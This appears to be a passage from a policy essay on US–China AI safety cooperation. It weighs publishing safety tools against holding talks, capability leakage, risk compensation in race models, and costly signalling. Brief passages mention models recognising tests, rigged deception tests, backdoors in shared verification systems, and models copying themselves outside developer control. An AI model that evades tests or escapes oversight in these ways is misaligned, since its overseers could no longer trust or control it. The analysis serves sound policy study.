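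The way governments present the results may affect whether companies keep cooperating. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites CAISI's reports on Chinese models in arguing that the United States should go on the offensive against China's developers. Even if the findings are accurate, a Chinese company that expects its rivals to exploit every fault it admits has good reason to admit fewer.

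### AI safety in parallel

If outside testing cannot reach the strongest systems, talks might at least show whether the people in charge of them know what they are doing. This is central to the approach Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to reduce risks for its own reasons, and so to make the most important decisions at home. Talks would help each side get better at safety and see what the other is doing, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

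Sheehan thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants talks to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks, without assuming anything about that side's intentions. For example, an American tester might ask a Chinese team how it makes sure that a model has not recognised a test. People who have worked on the problem will probably mention failed attempts, while people who have only read a briefing will say the problem is important. Americans could then combine their impression of the answer with an analysis of China's interests to estimate what China is likely to do.

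A good answer on the five-level scale suggests that the team has run tests and perhaps acted on them. It is much weaker evidence about the strongest internal systems, which the team may not be allowed to discuss or even test. A bad answer can also mislead. If China sends diplomats, as it mostly did to Geneva in 2024, they may give vague answers even when Chinese engineers know more.

Like Thorbecke, Sheehan opposes trading safety promises for access to chips. He argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss nothing but such a trade, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

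His argument is convincing for practices that depend on judgement. A company that tests for deception only because its government promised such tests in exchange for chips can easily choose scenarios that its model will pass. The argument is weaker for simple practices that the other side can check. A rule that companies must report certain incidents to a foreign government within a day might work fairly well even if their own government adopted it reluctantly.

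### Whether publishing first gives away leverage

Sheehan's objection to trading safety for chips does not rule out trading one safety practice for another. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wants a relationship with China based on balance and reciprocity, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Someone who applied that principle to AI safety might object to publishing an American test first, because once a Chinese company can download it, the Chinese government has no reason to offer anything in return.

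The objection assumes that the rival wants the practice and cannot easily get it elsewhere, but neither is certain for a general testing tool. It also assumes that the sender can credibly threaten to withhold the practice. If the sender wants to share it because a safer rival makes the sender safer too, withholding it would hurt the sender. A rival that understood this could offer nothing in return and wait. And if a private company owns the tool, its government may have no power to stop the release.

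Publication also usually leaves something to trade. A company that has downloaded a test may still want help interpreting the results. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that the two countries share how to run tests and keep the sensitive content to themselves. One of its examples is a laboratory study that measures whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound. The two sides could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for dangerous substances without revealing how their experts get a model to help, so each would still have knowledge the other wanted.

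The worry about leverage is therefore strongest for a practice that the rival badly wants, that only the sender has, and that a reader can use without help. Few AI safety practices seem to meet all three conditions, though a very good private set of tests for biological dangers might.

### An invented comparison

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All the numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose a government can publish a safety practice or offer it in talks. Publishing is worth

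*u* × *b* − *c* = 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

where *u* is the chance that the rival uses the published practice on the systems that matter, *b* is the benefit to the sender if it does, and *c* is the cost to the sender of publishing. Talks are worth

*q*(*v* × *b* + *r*) − *k* = *q*(0.6 × 10 + 3) − 0.5 = 9*q* − 0.5

where *q* is the chance that the talks succeed in passing on the practice, and *v* is the chance that the rival then uses it on the systems that matter. *v* is twice as high as *u* because the rival's engineers can ask questions. *r* is the value of whatever the rival shares or reports in return, and *k* is the cost of holding the talks, which the sender pays even if they fail.

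Talks are worth more than publishing when 9*q* − 0.5 is greater than 2, so *q* must be above about 0.28. If the rival would return nothing (*r* = 0), *q* would have to be above 0.42. If instead the practice were so easy to use that *u* was also 0.6, publishing would be worth 5 and *q* would have to be above 0.61.

The sender could also try talks first and publish if they failed. With the original numbers, that is worth

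9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 0.5 = 7*q* + 1.5

which beats talks alone whenever they might fail, and beats immediate publication if *q* is above about 0.07. On these numbers, then, even talks with a one-in-ten chance of success are worth trying before publication. The rival may guess that the sender will publish in the end, which weakens the sender's bargaining position. But it still has some reason to agree, because talks also come with help in using the practice.

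The most important factor the sum leaves out is delay. A sender that had kept a useful test private while the official AI dialogue lapsed would have left Chinese laboratories without it for two years. The sum also leaves out the benefit to everyone else who can use a published tool, such as a start-up in India or a university in Brazil. Counting either would favour publishing at once.

The calculation also assumes that *u* and *v* are known. Each is a probability that a rival applies a practice to the systems that matter, the fifth level of assurance, and neither governments nor outside testers have much evidence about that. Someone who set *u* at 0.1 instead of 0.3 would conclude that publishing is worth nothing, and no public evidence could prove them wrong.

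## What each channel gives away, and whether safeguards invite more risk

The comparison of publishing with talks set the sender's loss from publishing at 1 for convenience. Much of the real loss is capability leakage, which a careful sender can limit by choosing what to share and with whom. Risk compensation is harder to prevent, because a safeguard that works may lead a rival to use AI more boldly.

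### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

One of RAND's three examples of safety work that can leak capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who rate the model's answers can reward respect for freedom and equality, or loyalty to Chinese Communist Party ideology. Either way, the developer gets a model that is easier to steer. In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest and Williams (2024) point out that this also makes the model more useful for offensive purposes.

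Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can leak capability in a different way. They often consist of tasks with an automatic check for success. If a developer rewards the model each time it passes, the developer is training it to break into computers.

RAND's remaining example is mechanistic interpretability, research into what the parts of a model do, which developers hope to use as evidence that a model is safe enough for its purpose. A few discoveries in this field have inspired changes to the building blocks of AI models that made the models more efficient but no safer. Guest and Williams mention work that seems to have helped models handle longer texts. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls on chips.

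A reviewer can see before a release that a set of hacking tasks would also work as training material. Interpretability research is much harder to judge, because its value for building stronger models may become clear only when someone else develops the idea further, so the reviewer has no specific dangerous passage to cut.

RAND prefers non-technical topics because of these leaks. It suggests discussing risk management, incident reporting, red lines that would trigger more concern about a system, and lessons from running a safety institute. The United States could learn from China too. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to do it.

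RAND partly accepts the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, so a technique that saved DeepSeek two months of work would close a quarter of that gap.

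RAND's reply applies only to techniques the rival lacks. Alibaba was using RLHF by 2023, so withholding the basic method now would protect nothing. Delay in sharing a safety technique also leaves the rival's systems more dangerous in the meantime.

### Four risks and four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues consider leakage alongside other dangers. They list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

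- The work may make the most powerful AI systems anywhere more capable.
- It may help the rival catch up with the leader.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks may need to know those networks in detail.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by misusing shared computers or hiding a backdoor in a shared system.

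They then assess four areas of work. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including company safety frameworks and common rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods for testing models. Their ratings are:

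| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

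Protocols give away the least because the people who draft them mostly write down what all sides already know. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

The low rating has a drawback, because a protocol that contains only shared knowledge will not teach a rival's engineers much. It can still be useful if it makes their company do something the engineers already knew it should do, such as delay a release after a bad test result.

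Verification does well because it checks a claim someone has already made, so the two sides can agree in advance on what they will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft with fixed-resolution sensors over each other's territory. Inspectors at AI sites might still see too much, because someone who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner protects the building.

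A partner in a joint verification project could also plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system as open-source software and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. Publishing the software would make the diplomatic project safer, because neither government would have to rely only on its own engineers to find what the other side might have hidden.

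Infrastructure gets worse ratings because it has so many uses. A partner could run safety experiments on a shared computing cluster and also use it to train a hacking model. The other partners would have some chance of noticing, since the cluster is theirs too. Testing software is much less sensitive, and Bucknall and colleagues think frameworks like Inspect probably do not expose national secrets.

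Evaluations are risky partly because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and those methods can improve ordinary products. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks. The technique is useful in tests, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to improve. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk, so rivals could start with those.

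All these ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues attach no probabilities to "minimal" or "moderate". They leave out the benefits of cooperation and do not claim to have identified the best areas for it. A government could reasonably choose an area with moderate risks over one with minimal risks if it expected to prevent more accidents that way.

RAND, IAPS, and Bucknall and colleagues all consider shared rules and best practices relatively safe to discuss. But the 22 people who wrote the Bucknall paper include staff of both RAND and IAPS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups.

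### Revealing how strong a system is

Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of leak that can happen at a Track II meeting. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities (ones that serve both harmful and beneficial ends). Unintended capabilities disclosure is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how strong a country's or company's systems already are.

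The second kind can happen without anyone giving away a technical secret. Suppose an American tester mentions that her company has started checking whether its models can design a pathogen. Her Chinese colleagues may conclude that the models are close to having that ability. If she says the company has suddenly tightened its precautions, they may suspect a breakthrough. Advice can also be revealing, because some of it is useful only to people who have a model above a certain level of capability.

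A rival could use this information to look for a weak point or prepare a defence. It might also act more boldly once it knows what it faces.

The effect on the race to build stronger systems is less clear. Guest and Williams report on two models. In the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disclosure is dangerous. In the later one, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), disclosure adds to the danger only when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Disclosure could calm a race if each side had been overestimating the other, as security agencies that plan for the worst may well do.

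This creates a problem for assurance of use, because a company cannot show how it tests its strongest internal system without revealing something about what that system can do.

Guest and Williams suggest technical topics that should leak relatively little:

- **Multi-agent safety** deals with AI systems that behave badly when they interact. In 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading algorithms contributed to a sudden crash in financial markets.
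- **Power aversion** aims to stop AI systems from acquiring money or influence that their task does not call for. It could make a system less capable, so a rival would gain little advantage from it.
- **Anomaly detection** looks for signs that a system is behaving unusually, for example because someone has given it an input unlike anything in its training.

They also distinguish between tests for offensive abilities and tests for evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. Countries have more reason to share the evasive tests, since a rival would find it hard to use an AI system that escapes all human control as a weapon. The distinction isn't perfect. Guest and Williams note that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, has studied whether models can replicate on their own, and that this work might also help people build better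 agents.

This selective approach seems better than avoiding technical matters altogether. Excluding them would make it hard to deal with accidents like the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, which give rivals a reason to talk.

### Review and reach

A company can spend weeks reviewing a release with biologists, security officials and lawyers, and remove anything that worries them. But whatever remains reaches criminals as well as laboratories, and the company cannot withdraw it.

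A conversation reaches only a few people, but it is harder to review. The organisers can approve the agenda and slides in advance, but not the answers people give. The useful part of a meeting often begins with an unexpected question, which is also when someone is most likely to say too much. Guest and Williams add that participants may reveal something on purpose because they think it will build trust.

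States may also use meetings to gather intelligence, as the Cox committee alleged of the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. A participant can learn who works on what, which questions make a colleague uncomfortable, and whom to approach later. Guest and Williams leave espionage out of their analysis and say they would welcome work on it, so a meeting that keeps to their list of safer topics may still be unsafe to attend.

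Senders can reduce these risks by choosing participants who know the subject but have no access to the most sensitive projects, and by going over their answers beforehand. But too much preparation defeats the purpose, because a tester who may only read from approved notes can pass on little that the sender could not have published.

Which channel gives away more depends partly on whom the sender fears. Suppose an American institute has a set of realistic hacking tasks. If it shares them with one Chinese institute, Chinese developers may use them to train a stronger model. Publishing them would also let criminal groups do this with an open-weight model. Private sharing therefore protects the institute mainly from third parties, and only while the recipient keeps the tasks secret. Common definitions for reporting incidents, by contrast, would help neither a hacker nor a rival developer, so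 the sender would lose almost nothing by publishing them.

### When a safeguard increases use

Even if nothing leaks, a safeguard can disappoint because people change how they use the system it protects. The basic arithmetic is

total harm = harm per use × number of uses.

If a safeguard cuts harm per use by 25 percent and the number of uses stays the same, total harm falls by 25 percent. If use grows by a third, total harm returns to its original level, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. If use grows by 40 percent, total harm is 5 percent higher than before the safeguard (0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05).

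Growth in use can cancel out a small safety improvement much more easily than a large one. If a safeguard cuts harm per use by a fraction *s*, total harm returns to its original level when use grows by *s*/(1 − *s*). Growth of about 11 percent cancels out a 10 percent cut, but use would have to double to cancel out a 50 percent cut and increase tenfold to cancel out a 90 percent cut.

Only growth that the safeguard causes should count against it. If AI use would have grown by 40 percent in a year anyway, because the models are cheaper or better, the safeguard still prevents a quarter of the harm.

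Growth in use can be worthwhile for the country where it happens, since its people get the benefits along with the accidents. A foreign state that shared the safeguard to protect itself may get few of those benefits, so it could be worse off even if the recipient's decision to expand use was sensible.

The recipient may also start using AI for more dangerous jobs, which raises the harm per use again. RAND worries that if AI were easier to control, China would be more willing to use it in sensitive civilian and military systems. That could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put safer but still unreliable AI in places where a mistake might start a crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond China. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons.

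Safety practices probably differ in how much extra risk they invite. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice makes it easier for a hospital to justify using the chatbot. A rule that forbids a release after certain test results limits use directly. A test can have either effect. A company may delay a release because of a bad result or go ahead because of a good one, and going ahead is most dangerous when the good result is wrong.

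### What the race models assume

Competition gives developers a further reason to respond to safety improvements by taking more risk. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model of this, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains in plain terms. In the model, each company chooses how to balance safety against performance. A more powerful system brings a bigger reward if nothing goes wrong, but is more likely to cause a disaster.

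A safety breakthrough lets a company build an equally powerful system with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk. A company that uses the breakthrough only to reduce risk may fall behind competitors that use it to build more powerful systems. In some cases, competition leads companies to build new systems that are as dangerous as the old ones, even though everybody knows how to make them safer.

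If companies already build the most powerful systems they can, however, they have little room to take more risk, so almost any safety improvement makes a disaster less likely. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are reckless. If they are fairly cautious, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk.

It is much rarer for total risk to end up higher than before the breakthrough. According to Modeling Cooperation, this happens in the model only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. For most other activities, such as driving with seatbelts, it expects risk compensation to reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

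*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes a race between two states in which total risk rises more easily. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level can use the technology safely.

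A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but the more hostile a state is, the more it minds losing.

A one-round simplification with invented numbers shows how better safety can backfire. The state wants to minimise

*d* + *e* × *l*

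where *d* is the chance of a disaster and *l* is the chance of losing. Suppose that a cautious version of the technology carries a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing, while a bold version cuts the chance of losing to 30 percent. The state will choose the bold version if its chance of causing a disaster is below 0.05 + 0.3*e*. Now suppose researchers reduce that chance from 20 to 12 percent:

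| Enmity | Highest risk the state accepts | Choice and risk before | Choice and risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*e* = 0.3) | 14 percent | Cautious, 5 percent | Bold, 12 percent |
| High (*e* = 0.6) | 23 percent | Bold, 20 percent | Bold, 12 percent |

At low enmity, the research more than doubles the chance of a disaster, because the state switches to the bold version. The research lowers that chance at high enmity, where the state was already using the bold version. If researchers could reduce the risk of the bold version to below 5 percent, both kinds of state would be safer than before.

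The full model has similar thresholds. In one example with low enmity, where one state starts a level ahead, both states use the most powerful versions throughout the race if each use carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may too. A safety improvement that takes the risk from just above either threshold to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Once the risk is below 17 percent, further improvements reduce the danger.

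These percentages depend on numbers chosen for the example, so they are no guide to real AI systems. Stafford and colleagues also assume that each state acts as a single rational player, knows how advanced its rival is, and settles on the least dangerous of the stable strategies. Real governments may do worse. The results held when the researchers changed some other assumptions, for instance by adding more states or letting a disaster harm only the state that caused it.

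*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points in a similar direction. It summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. By that logic, a safeguard that lowers the risk could lead firms to race when they otherwise wouldn't.

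### Hostile rivals and rivals that are behind

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, more enmity between states never makes a disaster less likely. But it makes a safety improvement more likely to help, because hostile states are already taking the risks that the improvement might have encouraged. This conflicts with the usual instinct to share less with a more hostile rival. That instinct may still be right if the shared work would also leak capabilities, since a more hostile rival can do more harm with them.

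Leakage itself has a mixed effect in the model. A state so far behind that it has little chance of winning tends to wait, while one that is behind but has a decent chance may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If enmity is high, helping that second state catch up can make a disaster less likely, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, the same help can lead a state to join the race when it would otherwise have waited.

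*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done before. The experiment does not show how strongly falling behind would affect a government, because participants did not have to answer to generals or voters.

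Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help whichever state is behind. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to persuade both states not to use an especially risky technology.

Their more directly useful suggestion is that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, because a small improvement might persuade a government to use a weapon it had been holding back. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided partly because they fear terrible mistakes. The argument is much weaker for a company that already releases its strongest chatbot as soon as it can.

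Waiting is easier in private talks than in open research. Scientists normally publish improvements as they make them, and a laboratory that holds back a small advance cannot stop another from publishing it. A government that shares a safeguard privately can also ask for limits on how the rival uses it. Stafford and Trager study a bargain of this kind in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both states keep the bargain without outside enforcement because it serves their interests. A leader that had already published its discoveries would have nothing to withhold if the other state broke the bargain.

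## Whether releasing safety tools reassures a foreign government

A state that publishes its safety tools gives up that kind of leverage, but it may hope to gain some trust. If Chinese leaders concluded from American releases that the United States took AI accidents seriously and meant China no harm, they might feel less pressure to race and be less likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack.

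Releasing safety tools is much better evidence that a company takes AI risks seriously than that its government has good intentions. A company that has spent months writing tests for deception probably does worry about deceptive models, and a Chinese engineer can judge from the code how much thought went into the tests. But the engineer cannot tell from the code what the US government would do with a large lead in AI, and a government with hostile plans would also want to look harmless.

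### When an act reveals intentions

Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in crises and arms races. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their claims believable. They can tie their own hands by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money they will not get back, for instance on mobilising troops. A leader who was bluffing would be less willing to do either.

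In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy players can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Trustworthy states should be more willing, because they have less to lose by cooperating. Any state suffers if a rival exploits its goodwill, but a state that hopes to exploit the rival also gives up that chance when it cooperates.

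An invented example shows how much the difference between senders matters. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a sender is well-meaning and a 70 percent chance that it is selfish. They expect 80 percent of well-meaning senders to publish a certain safety tool, and 70 percent of selfish ones to do the same because it will win them customers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sender who publishes is well-meaning is

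(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33

so the release has moved their belief by only three points. Now take an act that 40 percent of well-meaning senders would perform but only 5 percent of selfish ones. An example might be delaying a profitable model for months and publishing the failed test that caused the delay. The same calculation gives

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

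Well-meaning senders are twice as likely to publish the tool as to accept the delay, but accepting the delay is far stronger evidence of good intentions because selfish senders so rarely do it.

The officials can also learn something when a sender does not act:

| Act | Belief before | Belief if the sender does it | Belief if the sender does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the tool | 30 percent | 33 percent | 22 percent |
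| Accepting the delay | 30 percent | 77 percent | 21 percent |

On these numbers, a sender loses more trust by withholding an ordinary release than it would have gained by publishing it. A company that has published safety tools for years may therefore get little credit for the next one but cause alarm if it stops.

Publishing more is not an easy way to build trust either. Sixteen ordinary releases would have as much effect as the one act that requires a sacrifice, but only if each release were independent evidence. The releases would not be independent, because a company that publishes one tool to win customers will publish the next for the same reason.

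### Who pays, and when

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It took four kinds of cost from earlier research, including Fearon's two, and all of them could apply to a safety tool:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A company promises to run its published test on every new model and report the scores |
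| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens next | A company pays its staff to write the tool |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens next | A company commits itself to helping foreign users for five years |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the money | A company pays a deposit and gets it back by keeping its promise to test |

An ordinary release is mainly a sunk-cost signal, and a weak one. Anthropic needed a tool like Petri to test its own models, so it would have paid for most of the work anyway. An observer should count only the extra cost of publishing, which is small.

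Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise a more serious problem. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs are poorly suited to this. A state that expects AI to make it dominant, and plans to exploit that dominance, has even more to gain than a restrained state from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime, so it would willingly accept the same costs and wait. In the invented example, the share of selfish senders who accept the delay could then rise from 5 percent to 40 percent or more, and the delay would no longer reassure anyone.

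Intentions can also change. Chinese officials might correctly judge that the present American government is restrained and still worry about the next one, or about what the present one would want once it had the power. Patell and Guest see some value in regular diplomacy, because each meeting gives the other side fresh evidence. But they regard private assurances as "cheap talk", which proves little because it requires no sacrifice. They are more optimistic about cases where rivals doubt that AI will bring such dominance, since moderate reassurance might then be enough.

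Not everyone accepts that reassurance requires sacrifice. In the model in *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022), states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public narrative. Hiding hostile aims is itself a burden, because a government that wants its companies, officials and voters to work against a rival will find it awkward to keep praising that rival in public. If this is right, Chinese officials should pay attention to what the American government says alongside the releases.

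### A laboratory test of trust

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the participants at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile. Each participant knew their own type, but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds.

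Each pair played two rounds, and in each round both players chose whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earned the most, $1, if both cooperated. A hostile player earned $1 by betraying a partner who cooperated. A player who cooperated and was betrayed got nothing. With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate only if the partner is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate too. The first round had the same structure, but its payoffs ranged from one-fifth of to twice those in the second.

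When little was at stake in the first round, hostile players often cooperated to win their partner's trust, and benign players accounted for less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. When the stakes were highest, benign players accounted for nearly 85 percent, but they seldom dared to cooperate. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were high enough to make a cooperative move informative but low enough that they would still risk making one.

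Kydd predicted this pattern, but the effect was weaker than in his theory. He argued that states seeking only security can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. In the experiment, when a partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Publishing a safety tool resembles the first round of a game with very low stakes. If officials start at 30 percent trust and need 50 percent before they will take a risk themselves, an ordinary release that raises their trust to 33 percent will not change what they do. Experiments with students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to how governments behave. Officials have more time and information, but they also have much more to lose.

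*Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which costly signals most changed the minds of the Americans who needed reassurance least, driving opinions further apart. By analogy, an American release of safety tools might please the Chinese researchers who already favour cooperation without persuading the security officials who oppose it.

### Announced steps that invite a response

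In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to start building trust with a rival without waiting for a treaty. Under his plan, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), the state takes a series of conciliatory steps on its own. It announces each step beforehand as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. It continues for a considerable time, even if the other side does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions*, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

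President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), the Soviet government printed the speech in full in newspapers with 10 million readers, and stopped jamming the Voice of America so that people could hear it. Khrushchev then matched the initiative. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests.

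IAI's *Just GRIT and Bear It* credits the same approach with later helping George H. W. Bush advance arms control. But the effect of Kennedy's initiative is hard to separate from that of other events. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments, and Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a test ban in the same speech. The United States had also carried out a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, so it may have given up less by pausing than it seemed to.

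Releases of AI safety tools rarely follow Osgood's rules. A company usually announces a tool to the whole world on the day it publishes it, without asking the Chinese government for anything. It may then release nothing more for a year. A release also can't be undone, which conflicts with Osgood's condition that each step should be easy to reverse.

A closer equivalent would be for the United States to announce that CAISI, the government's testing institute, would publish one set of tests every three months for two years. The United States could invite China to publish its own tests, on any danger China chose. CAISI would publish its next set even if China published nothing.

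### The same offer from an enemy

Even a well-designed offer may fail because of who makes it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, and Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, reviews the early work on it. In a study from the last years of the Cold War, Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked passers-by in California about a nuclear disarmament plan. Both superpowers would halve their long-range weapons at once and make further cuts later. The researchers told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The share who thought it was good for the United States or at least even-handed was:

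- 90 percent if they believed it was Reagan's
- 80 percent if they believed it was the analysts'
- 44 percent if they believed it was Gorbachev's

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the same idea with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Arabs and Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not. In a third study, the researchers tested whether people interpreted a plan's terms differently depending on who they thought had written it.

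The suspicion is reasonable up to a point. A rival usually proposes what suits it, so who proposed a plan is some evidence about the plan. But the disarmament plan was the same whichever name was on it, and the gap between 90 and 44 percent seems too large to be caution alone.

A rival state's safety tools should meet less distrust than its peace plans, because an engineer can run a tool and see whether it finds faults. A minister who reads a one-page summary of an American release cannot check it that way, so a tool could be popular in Chinese laboratories while Chinese ministries remain suspicious of it.

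### What publishers say they gain

Publishers have often explained how openness serves them. In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta would lose little by giving its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta also wanted outside developers to improve its software and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had long depended on Apple's.

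Zuckerberg also discussed China in the letter, arguing that closing American models would not keep them from adversaries, who are good at espionage and could steal them. He thought the United States should instead build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government and its allies, to give them a lasting lead. A Chinese official reading this would find openness presented as a way to stay ahead of China. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish, so the company could evidently change its policy when its interests changed.

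OpenAI explained its release in more openly national terms. When it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he looked forward to people building on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI later built its safety filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, on those models.

Anthropic's case for Petri was mainly about safety: it argued that no single organisation could find all the ways AI systems fail, so it wanted others to have good tools. This reason sounds sincere, and handing Petri to an independent non-profit is consistent with it. But Anthropic's first published results ranked a Claude model joint first, which a competitor could take for advertising.

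The US government has also given a strategic motive for releasing open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, says the country needs leading open models "founded on American values". The plan says these models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. This is far from the cooperative narrative in Yoder and Spaniel's model. If a government publicly describes open models as an instrument of competition, a competitor is unlikely to see their release as a gesture of goodwill.

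These statements mostly concern general-purpose models, which a company can use to attract customers and set technical standards. A company has less commercial motive to publish an auditing tool, though it may still gain recruits, free bug reports and influence over how others test. A safety tool should therefore be slightly more reassuring than an open model, but not to an official who sees both as parts of one American campaign.

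### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Chinese official statements on openness tend to be about access and development. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (《全球人工智能治理倡议》) of October 2023 opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development ("利用技术垄断和单边强制措施制造发展壁垒"). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products. From this point of view, an American release is welcome but does not make up for the chips and models the United States withholds from China.

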